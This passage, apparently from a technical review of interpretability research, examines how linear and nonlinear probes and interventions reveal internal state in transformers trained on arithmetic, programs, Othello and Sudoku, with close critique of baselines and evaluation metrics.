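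How much a model computes while reading also seems to depend on the answer format shown in its examples. When the examples showed only the results, "B = 5, A = 6", probe accuracy before the answer rose to 69.7% for B and 34.8% for A. Qwen2.5-7B was still right 77.8% of the time when it had to answer without any intermediate steps, so it can evidently do much of this arithmetic without writing it down.

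Probe accuracy before the written steps was 43.7% for a variable that the question did not require, close to the 47.7% for a required variable that also took one step. Accuracy later rose to 100% only for the required variable. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids computing values it doesn't need. The later difference is weak evidence for this, because the written steps include the required value and leave out the other one.

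They also replaced hidden states in one problem with states from another and checked whether the answer changed to match. The written steps, including results such as "B = 5", stayed in place. Replacing the states at the most recent relevant written step often changed the final answer, while replacing those at the original problem had little effect. This shows that Qwen2.5-7B relies on written results when it has them.

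### Which quantities a word problem needs

Two years earlier, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had probed for the structure of word problems. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on generated problems in which each sentence defines one quantity in terms of others. In a simplified version, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y, which requires X but not E. The training solutions contained only the necessary steps, and the model learned to leave out the others almost always.

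To do this, the model has to determine which quantities are necessary, at the latest by the time it writes each step. Ye and colleagues tested whether it had done so before writing anything. They placed the name of a quantity between two markers after the question, and trained a probe to predict whether the quantity was necessary from the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23 operations.

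This study does the most to rule out order and position as explanations. The generator shuffled the sentences of every problem, so a quantity's position in the text did not indicate whether the solution needed it. No solution template appeared in both the training and test problems. Ye and colleagues also replaced the question with one about a different, randomly chosen quantity, which changed what the solution needed but not the rest of the text. The probe was still right 93.4% of the time, and probes on an untrained network did much worse.

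The wording still gives one clue about which quantities are unnecessary. In the example above, E appears only in its own definition, so no other quantity can depend on it, and counting how often each name appears is enough to identify E as unnecessary. Counting would fail if another unnecessary quantity depended on E, but it could still give a fairly high baseline accuracy. Comparing against an untrained network only partly controls for this, since a baseline that uses word counts might score higher than the untrained network.

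A more serious difficulty is that the model receives the quantity's name and processes it through all its layers, so the probe may be reading an answer that the model works out at that point. Ye and colleagues also trained a small change to the model's input vectors together with the probe, which could help elicit the answer. They report that the model had worked out which quantities depend on which before it saw any question, but their results show only that the trained model can determine a dependency once it receives the two names. The work of Zhong and colleagues has the same limitation, because they also append the statement they ask about.

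The probe's errors often matched the model's. With the replaced questions, the model included a quantity that the solution did not need 332 times on 15-operation problems. The probe correctly classified the quantity as unnecessary in only 105 of those cases (32%) and made the same mistake as the model in the rest. This suggests that the probe detects something related to the model's choice of steps, although some quantities may simply be hard for both.

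Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that the problems are extremely unnatural. They do read strangely, with sentences about the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school. The objection is stronger against conclusions about how language models in general solve word problems than against the narrower finding about this model, which relied on controls that the artificial text made possible.

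### The state of a program

Running a program shows the value of each variable after each line, which provides exact labels for every step of its execution. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), an early paper to use such labels, trained probes, from linear ones to small MLPs, to predict a program's intermediate states from a language model's hidden states while the model was writing the program. The programs moved through a simple grid world, and the probes could recover both current and future states.

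A model can also handle programs without keeping a full record of their state. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a transformer trained on lists of variable assignments, using linear probes at the end of each line to predict the value of every variable at that point. Even at the best layer, the probes predicted only 30.87% of the assigned values correctly and the complete state only 8.90% of the time, although the model performed well on its task. Experiments that replaced hidden states suggested that the model follows only the assignments relevant to the variable it has to report. It can do this once it reaches the question, because attention lets it look back at the earlier lines.

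For ordinary Python code, a probe's apparent success depends on the baseline. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed four code models for the final value of a variable, as determined by running the program. In three of the models, the probe was 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among all possible values. But a prompt usually shows only a few values, and guessing among those is right about 31% of the time. The probes were 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as this second kind of guessing, and no model's improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that the probe cannot separate what the model has computed from what the prompt already shows.

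Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, moved from single programs to large software projects. They recorded two language models working as agents that read files, edited code and ran tests over many steps. After every edit, a program checked whether the code parsed and which tests it passed. Logistic probes predicted these properties from the agent's hidden states, with an AUC of up to 0.83 for passing all the tests and up to 0.84 for failing fewer tests than at the start. The training and test sets shared no tasks, and shuffled labels gave an AUC of 0.50.

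These controls do not rule out two simple sources of information. The agent's context often contains the output of tests it has just run, so the probe may be detecting those results. The probe could also predict success from the difficulty of the task, without using any information about whether the code is correct.

Silva and colleagues also found that probes could predict properties of the code up to about 25 steps ahead, which they interpret as evidence that the agent anticipates its future edits. But the median run in their data had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later, or has the same test results. A probe that reads only the code's current properties would therefore predict its later ones fairly well. Scoring the probe only on cases where the properties change would show whether the agent anticipates them.

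## Transformers trained on Othello

A transcript of the board game Othello never shows the board. Each move names only the square where a player put a disc, and that disc can change colour many times afterwards. Researchers therefore often use small transformers trained on these transcripts to test whether a network can infer a state that its input doesn't describe.

### A board the model never sees

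Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board, and Black moves first. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose the centre has black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which traps the same disc diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it back to white. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but the transcript, "C5, C6", doesn't mention D5.

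In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares outside the centre. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%. A third model, trained on a much smaller set of human championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

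### From black and white to mine and theirs

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the transformer improved the linear probe only slightly but greatly improved the nonlinear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

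A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Their linear probes reached 90.9% accuracy at the first layer examined and 99.6% near the top of the network, compared with at most 75.0% when the labels were black and white. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) obtained almost the same accuracies with the "mine" and "theirs" labels and found that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model.

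The opening above shows how the two kinds of label behave:

| Moves so far | To move | E5 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | Black, mine | White, theirs |
| C5 | White | Black, theirs | Black, theirs |
| C5, C6 | Black | Black, mine | White, theirs |

E5 never flips, but its relative label changes with every turn. D5 flips on both moves and keeps the same relative label.

Let $r$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $p$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

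$$c = p \cdot r$$

A hidden state with one coordinate for $r$ and another for $p$ determines the colour, but predicting the colour from these coordinates is the XOR problem again. A linear probe cannot compute the product of $r$ and $p$, but an MLP can, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded. Two linear probes, one for Black's turns and one for White's, would also work, because $p$ is constant within each group.

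This account also roughly predicts the colour probe's accuracy. About 47% of squares in the test positions are empty. A probe that finds every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would be right 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of the time, close to the 75% Nanda and colleagues observed. Their colour probe may have been detecting little more than which squares were occupied.

The relative labels suit the game because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between the players at every turn. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, citing the choice between the two labellings as an example.

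Their untrained baseline is less useful because its probe probably did not train properly. The probe scored between 34% and 37%, well below what always answering "empty" would achieve. Linear probes on Li and colleagues' untrained networks were right 71% to 73% of the time, which better indicates what random layers preserve.

### Placing discs and flipping them

Part of the board state can be inferred from a game transcript without tracking flips. Garg measured how much, using a baseline that uses the record of which player placed each disc but doesn't simulate flips. It classified squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for chance.

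In this re-analysis, the linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, which is far above chance but below the floor, so it recovered −30% of the headroom. With the relative labels, the linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the headroom. This is good evidence that the hidden states encode the effect of the flips, and not just a record of who played where.

The colour probe's negative result shows only that a score of 0.74 is no evidence of a computed board, although the same hidden states do contain one. Garg's nonlinear probe recovered only 45% of the headroom, equivalent to an accuracy of about 0.89, whereas Li and colleagues' MLP reached 98.3% accuracy, or about 92% of the headroom above the same floor. Garg's lower figure therefore probably reflects a weaker decoder.

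### Editing the decoded board

If the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves, changing that representation should change the moves. After Black's C5, White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6. If D5 were white instead of black, they would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. An edit that makes the model treat D5 as white should remove C6 and add B5, D3 and F5. No real game can reach the position with D5 white, because Black's first move always flips a disc.

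Li and colleagues made such edits through their nonlinear probe. They adjusted the hidden state $x$ at the last move in small steps,

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss when the desired board serves as the label and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth upward, since later layers could otherwise restore the original disc using information from before the edit. Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at every layer.

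Both groups compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. Each row covers 1,000 test cases:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, boards that it cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear direction, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
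| Linear direction, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

A random disturbance could make the old predictions worse, but it would not produce exactly the moves that the rules allow on a different board. The unreachable boards strengthen the result because the model cannot have memorized what follows them. These experiments are therefore much stronger evidence of use than the proof-steering experiments in the previous section, where the answer was only true or false.

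However, the board representation explains only part of how the model predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30 onward, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model has several mechanisms, including simpler ones that work when few squares are empty.

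In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such mechanisms in individual neurons. They fitted small decision trees to predict a neuron's activity from the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 5, the tree reached an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons respond to a single pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a trapped diagonal.

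Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most positions the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

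### Several rule sets in one model

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size on pairs of games. One game in each pair was usually standard Othello, and the other was one of three variants:

- NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
- DelFlank removes trapped discs, starts from a different position and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.
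- Iago has the standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

They trained separate linear probes for the two games in each model and compared the probe directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between standard Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers, and for DelFlank it was about 0.67. Editing the model's representation of the board in one game with the other game's directions worked nearly as well as using that game's own directions, even for DelFlank. The models therefore seem to use one representation of the board for both games.

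For Iago, the similarity was 0.03, but rotating one set of directions to fit the other raised it to 0.98. Such a rotation can bring even random directions to 0.68, so 0.68 is the fairer baseline. Chawla and colleagues ran a better test, using a single rotation fitted to hidden states from training games. When they applied it to new standard games at any layer except the last, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

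Sharing a board between two games creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both but lead to different boards, as in standard Othello and NoMidFlip. A probe trained to identify which of these two games was being played did no better in the first four layers than a baseline that used only the moves, but it was about 90% accurate from layer 5. Chawla and colleagues located a small group of components around that layer and pushed their outputs towards one game or the other. Normally, 48% of the probability given to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in standard Othello. Pushing the outputs towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

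The model trained on standard Othello and DelFlank did not track both boards at once. Long transcripts that are legal in both games almost never come from DelFlank, because its players have many other legal moves. On these transcripts, probes for the standard board were about 99% accurate at layer 5 and probes for the DelFlank board about 67%, although the DelFlank probes worked well on ordinary DelFlank games.

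### Shared structure in the probe directions

An ordinary linear probe for the board has 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built them from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each label and a linear map $M$ that turns the hidden state $h$ into a matrix. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

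$$r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c$$

For any square and label, this is still a linear function of the hidden state. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Edits based on the smaller probe reduced errors in predicted moves almost to zero.

The saving overstates how much structure the probe revealed. Adding the same vector to all three directions for a square does not change the ordinary probe's predictions, so two directions per square are enough. That alone reduces the count to 128 × 512 = 65,536.

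The learned square vectors are more informative, because nothing in the probe's design specifies which squares are neighbours. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in the vectors' similarity. The figure was 24% when random codes for the same boards replaced the model's hidden states, so correlations between nearby discs account for some of the geometry but not all of it. The paper does not claim that the model computes with these square and label vectors.

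### Reading illegal moves

Othello's rules govern how one board becomes the next, rather than the board at a single moment. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether probes could detect a broken rule. In 800 games, they replaced one move with an illegal move of one of three kinds: one to an occupied square, one that traps nothing, or one that only the opponent could make. The legal and illegal versions had the same earlier moves, so only the last token differed.

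A linear probe on the layer 5 hidden state at that token separated legal from illegal moves with an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.94. A second probe that also classified the type of violation was right 77.6% of the time. It was least accurate for moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because many of these moves repeat an earlier token. The study did not compare the probes with a baseline that uses only the moves, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy depends on the model computing the board state.

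Cao and colleagues also devised a detector that needs no labelled violations. It treats an unusually small change in the hidden state from one token to the next, compared with legal games, as a possible sign of a violation. Its AUC was about 0.68, rising to about 0.75 when they first converted the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each state using a few of many learned directions. Both figures are well below the trained probe's.

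Such detectors have errors to find, even though the model's top predictions are almost perfect. When Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 complete games from the model, 115 contained an illegal move. An error rate of only about 0.2% per move is enough to produce that many over 58 sampled moves per game.

### What counts as a world model

Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. By that definition Othello-GPT has one, and the edits show that it also uses this representation to predict moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the argument to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and had similar board features.

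In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard, that a network with a world model should rely on it when learning something new. They trained a 12-layer transformer and four other kinds of network on Othello, and the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned the transformer separately on 100 datasets, each with 100 examples of boards randomly labeled 0 or 1.

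If the model relies on the board, two transcripts that lead to the same board should receive the same prediction, and different boards should often receive different ones. All the transcripts came from reorderings of one set of ten opening moves, so recognizing which moves had occurred was not enough. A score of 0 means no better than an uninformative model, and 1 is perfect:

| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
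|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer treat identical boards more consistently, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The other four networks also got worse at this, though they did become more consistent about identical boards. The trained transformer had more trouble distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves (a score of 0.458) than boards that allow different ones (0.625). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's learning favours the set of legal moves over the board itself.

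A model could score low on different boards even if it represents the board. Random labels can give opposite values to two boards that differ in one disc, but a model that represents each square by its own direction would naturally make similar predictions for similar boards. The result for identical boards is harder to dismiss, because a fine-tuned model that relied only on the board would always give them the same prediction. Hidden states also contain some information about how the game reached the current board. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, could decode which discs the last move had flipped. Fine-tuned models may learn to use this information as readily as the board.

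Vafa and colleagues' own results on less arbitrary tasks are more favourable to the model. They fine-tuned transformers to judge three properties of the board, and earlier training on Othello raised accuracy on all of them:

| Task | Not trained on Othello | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
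| Whether Black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

What the model learned about Othello therefore carries over to new questions about the board. The evidence is consistent with a model that computes the board state and uses it to predict legal moves, but also uses other information from the transcript.

The training games also matter. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games had neither problem. This may be because random play leads to many unusual positions, where tracking the discs is more useful than relying on common sequences of moves.

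## Transformers trained on Sudoku

A Sudoku transcript lists every filled cell, so unlike Othello-GPT, a network trained on these transcripts doesn't have to infer the board. The transcript does not list the digits each empty cell can still take. The 9 × 9 grid has 27 units (9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes of 3 × 3 cells), and each unit must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box. For example, if the row contains 2, 5 and 9, the column 1, 5 and 7, and the box 2, 3 and 8, the candidates are 4 and 6.

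### Candidates in the output scores

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to read candidates from such a model, and did so without training a probe. They trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions that list the cells in the order a solver program filled them. The transformer solved 87.2% of test puzzles, or 94.2% when it kept the five most probable partial solutions at each step.

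The model writes each placement as a row, a column and a digit, so Shah and colleagues could supply the row and column of any empty cell and look at the model's scores for the nine digits. If the solver had $k$ candidates for the cell, they took the $k$ digits with the highest scores. On puzzles the model solved, these digits overlapped with the solver's candidates by 93.2% on average when 35 cells were filled and by 99.4% when 75 were. For a cell with three candidates, three random digits would overlap by 33% on average.

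Because no probe was trained, the results can't come from a probe that learned to compute the candidates itself. But the model received the cell's coordinates first, so it may have worked out the candidates only when prompted. The figures for nearly full grids are also weak evidence about candidates, because most empty cells then have only one left, and the overlap mainly measures whether the model fills them correctly.

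### Cells, candidates and units

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a model with the same dimensions on 2.7 million puzzles. They encode each placement as a single token, such as "R3C5=9" for a 9 in row 3, column 5, which gives 729 placement tokens. The training traces come from a solver that fills forced cells first and guesses when none remain. The traces include failed guesses, with special tokens marking where each guess begins and where the solver abandons it. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 held-out puzzles.

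Another special token separates the clues from the solution. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained logistic probes on the 576-dimensional hidden state at this token after each of the eight layers. They used 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing.

| Target | Probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81, each choosing among nine digits | About 80% correct |
| Whether a digit is a candidate for a cell | 729, yes or no | Every candidate set exactly right in layers 4 to 6 |
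| Whether a digit appears in a unit | 243, yes or no | Perfect in the middle layers and still so in the last |

They had expected the model to represent the board cell by cell, as Othello-GPT does. After the first probes performed worse than hoped, they changed the probe target to candidates, citing how the "mine" and "theirs" labels had improved probing for Othello. They concluded that the model organizes the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of by cells.

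The two successful targets are closely related. If each unit has the value 1 when it contains the digit and 0 otherwise, the digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when the values of the cell's three units add up to 0. A linear probe that can read the three values can therefore also identify candidates, using a cut-off between 0 and 1 on their sum.

### The geometry of the candidate directions

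Kniazev and Fijalkow's evidence for units also includes the angles between the candidate probes' directions. Suppose that the direction for a digit in one cell is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of length 1, for the cell's row, column and box:

$$v = u_{\text{row}} + u_{\text{column}} + u_{\text{box}}$$

The squared length of $v$ is 3, and the dot product of the directions for two cells that share $s$ units is $s$, so their cosine similarity is $s/3$. Two cells in the same row but different boxes should therefore have a similarity of 1/3, and two cells in the same row and box should have 2/3. At layer 6, the measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65.

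This match is not decisive, because a representation organized by cell can produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose the hidden state instead has a separate perpendicular direction for the digit in each of the 81 cells. A cell's candidate probe could then give equal weight to the 20 other cells in that cell's row, column and box. The probes for two cells in the same row but different boxes would share 7 of these 20 cells and have a similarity of 0.35. If the two cells were also in the same box, their probes would share 13 and have a similarity of 0.65.

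The two accounts make different predictions for cells that share no unit. A band is a horizontal group of three boxes, and a stack is a vertical one. The first two columns of numbers below are calculations from the layout of the grid, and the last gives Kniazev and Fijalkow's measurements at layer 6:

| What the two cells share | Organized by unit | Organized by cell | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
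| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| No unit, but the same band | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| No unit, but the same stack | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The last three rows clearly support organization by unit. The pattern is weaker in other layers. In the last layer, the three values were 0.22, 0.22 and 0.12, closer to the predictions for organization by cell. This may be because the model is about to choose a particular cell to fill.

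### What the clues already give away

A perfect score on the unit probes does not show that the model inferred anything. A digit can appear only once in a unit, so its presence there equals the number of matching placement tokens in the input. A linear probe on token counts would therefore also score perfectly. To detect a 5 in row 1, it would only have to add the counts of nine tokens, from "R1C1=5" to "R1C9=5". Such a probe would also be perfect for candidates and for the digits in cells, so the floor (see the earlier section on baselines) is 1 for all three targets and there is no headroom. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not run this baseline, but its score can be deduced from the rules of Sudoku.

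The hidden state at the end of the clues is more informative than the scores suggest, because the model has to collect the clues there from many earlier tokens. A vector of 576 numbers has room for 243 perpendicular directions, one for each combination of unit and digit, but not for 729, one for each combination of cell and digit. The model collects the unit totals perfectly but retains the contents of individual cells less well. It doesn't need to keep them in this hidden state, because attention can still retrieve them from the clue tokens.

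Even the 80% accuracy for cells may not mean that the model records individual cells. A filled cell's digit always appears in all three of the cell's units, so a probe could add up the three unit values for each digit and choose the digit with the highest total. This rule can fail only when another digit also appears in all three units. With 24 clues in random positions and ties broken at random, it would be right for about 80% of filled cells. With 30 clues the figure would be about 69%, although a probe could improve on this by using neighbouring units.

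The cell probes also had less training data. An empty cell has no label, so each probe could presumably use only the puzzles in which its cell held a clue. With 24 to 30 clues per puzzle, that is roughly 1,500 to 1,900 of the 5,120 training puzzles. More data might raise the probes' accuracy, so the gap between 80% and 100% is not an exact measure of how much information the hidden state has lost.

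An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, since its attention also mixes the clue tokens together. The trained model's early layers provide a partial substitute. The unit probes' errors fell close to zero only at layer 4, so the first few layers seem to make the unit totals easier to decode.

### Overwriting the unit directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards at the end of the clues, along with the model's hidden state one step later, after a digit $d$ had gone into some cell. They copied three components of the later state into the earlier one:

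$$x' = x + \sum_{S}\big(\hat w_{S,d}\cdot x_{\text{later}} - \hat w_{S,d}\cdot x\big)\,\hat w_{S,d}$$

Here $S$ runs over the cell's row, column and box, and $\hat w_{S,d}$ is the probe direction for digit $d$ in unit $S$, scaled to length 1. The edit should make the model treat $d$ as already present in all three units and therefore stop placing $d$ in the cell.

The edit changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases. The model's score for the original placement averaged 16.8 before the edit and fell by as much as 24.8, depending on the layer. A fall of 1 cuts a token's odds relative to an unchanged alternative by a factor of 2.7.

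The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top prediction also changed in 98.7% of cases at the earliest layer tested, before the clear unit representation appears. The size of the fall is more informative, at 14.0 and 8.7 in the first two layers tested but between 19 and 25 from the fourth onward. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not compare the edit with random changes of the same size, and they acknowledge that their evidence for these directions depends on one kind of intervention.

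They also report that the new top prediction was a valid placement on the original board in 73% to 76% of cases at the two most affected layers, and take this as a sign that the edited state remained coherent. They count a placement as valid if it breaks no rule immediately. With 24 to 30 random clues, a random digit in a random empty cell would be valid 40% to 49% of the time, so the edited model did better than chance but still broke a rule in about a quarter of cases.

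Kniazev and Fijalkow ran a more specific test on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each weight the tokens separately. Some heads in the middle layers attend mostly to clues from one box or from a group of three rows or columns. The researchers replaced the output of three such heads with its average over many puzzles. The scores of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in each head's own region and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in a comparison region. Each head therefore helps to lower the scores of illegal placements in its own region.

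The model is organized by unit more in the middle of the network than at the end, where it selects moves by individual cell. In the last MLP, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that respond when a particular cell has only one candidate left, with at least one neuron for each of the 81 cells. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3. This is enough to select the right placement because the correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of such cases. On boards with two such cells, they took the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and set them to their average activity. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly.

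### The same probes at other layers and steps

If a probe trained at one layer works at another without retraining, both layers encode the feature in the same direction and on a similar scale. Unit probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 were nearly perfect on all four, but probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the representation is absent from the early layers and appears at layer 4. Failed transfer alone would not show that it is absent, because the early layers could encode the same facts in other directions. Transfer between the later layers is also partly expected, because information tends to persist in the residual stream.

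They also applied the probes from the end of the clues to later tokens in the solution. The share of exact matches fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up, but the AUC stayed at about 1 for layers 4 to 7. Since AUC depends only on the ranking, it can stay at 1 while the scores drift below the cut-off:

| | Score for a digit that is present | Score for a digit that is absent | AUC | Digits labelled present |
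|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the clues | 2 | −2 | 1 | Those that are present |
| Late in the solution | −1 | −5 | 1 | None |

The cut-off is 0 in both rows, so late in the solution, when nearly all the digits are present, the probe labels every digit absent.

Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the fall to this fixed cut-off, which the probes learned on boards where most digits were still missing from most units. The scores themselves must also have moved, because a cut-off that separates two groups perfectly still does so when one group grows. One possible reason is that attention averages over tokens, so each placement may contribute less as the number of placements grows. Whatever the reason, the direction still carries the information, and only the cut-off needs refitting.

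### Models that revise a whole grid

A Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) takes in the whole grid at once and revises its answer over several rounds instead of writing one placement after another. It has two hidden states for each cell, a low-level state that it updates often and a high-level state that it updates less often and uses to produce the answer. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, probed a version with 27 million parameters on very hard Sudoku puzzles. These are the linear probes' accuracies for the high-level state:

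| Target, for each cell | First round | Sixteenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit it contains, if any | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Whether it was a clue | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Whether its digit is correct | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| Whether its digit is repeated in the row | 74.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether its digit is repeated in the column | 74.1% | 87.8% |
| Whether its digit is repeated in the box | 74.0% | 87.5% |

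The HRM's hidden states preserve cell contents much better than the single state that Kniazev and Fijalkow probed. This is unsurprising, since the HRM has a separate position for every cell and does not have to compress the board into one vector.

Rodrigues and Kang interpret the rising accuracies as a sign that information about the solution becomes more accessible over the rounds, but they do not report how often each answer was true. In their intervention experiments on 1,000 puzzles, the model's final answer was right for 81.8% of cells. A probe that always predicted "correct" would therefore be about as accurate as the trained probe, which scored 82.5%. The scores for repeated digits may also have risen partly because repetitions became rarer. AUC would have avoided this problem.

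The same difficulty affects the results for mazes, where the model must draw a route through a 30 × 30 grid. Probes predicted whether the drawn route was valid with 84.6% accuracy after the first round and 95.7% after the last. But the share of valid routes rose from about 25% to 93%, so always guessing the more common outcome would be about 75% accurate after the first round and 93% after the last. The probes' accuracy rose, but their advantage over that guess shrank. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, probes predicted whether a cell's colour would change with 97.2% accuracy, but again the paper reports no base rate.

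The computation may also be unfinished at the last round. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, studied a smaller relative of the HRM and raised its share of solved puzzles from 59.2% to 87.5% by running it for 512 rounds instead of 16. However, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, the HRM often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

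Rodrigues and Kang next removed each probe direction from the hidden state $z$ while the model was running:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

On both Sudoku and mazes, the effect was small and similar to that of removing random directions, but setting the entire high-level state to zero in every round lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 percentage points. They did not try removing directions on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that a direction can be easy to decode without mattering to the model's computation.

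This gap is clearer in the mazes. Probes could predict whether a route was valid with similar accuracy from the high-level state (95.7%) and the low-level state (92.1%). But replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth round onward, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

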